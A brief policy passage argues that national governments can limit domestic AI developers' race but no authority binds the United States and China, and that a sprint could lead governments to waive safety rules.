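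Companies differ from states mainly in having a government above them. If American developers are caught in a race that none of them wants, Congress could limit the pace of development for all of them, and each would know that its domestic competitors were bound too. No authority can do the same for the United States and China. A domestic limit also doesn't bind foreign developers, which is why the argument about authoritarian states keeps coming up even in proposals to slow down. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) found the United States and China still racing in September while both voiced concern about the risks.

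An exit from an AI treaty would also weaken domestic regulation, which in ordinary competition can make companies keep safeguards they would otherwise drop. In a sprint, the government itself would want results as soon as possible and could waive its rules to get them.
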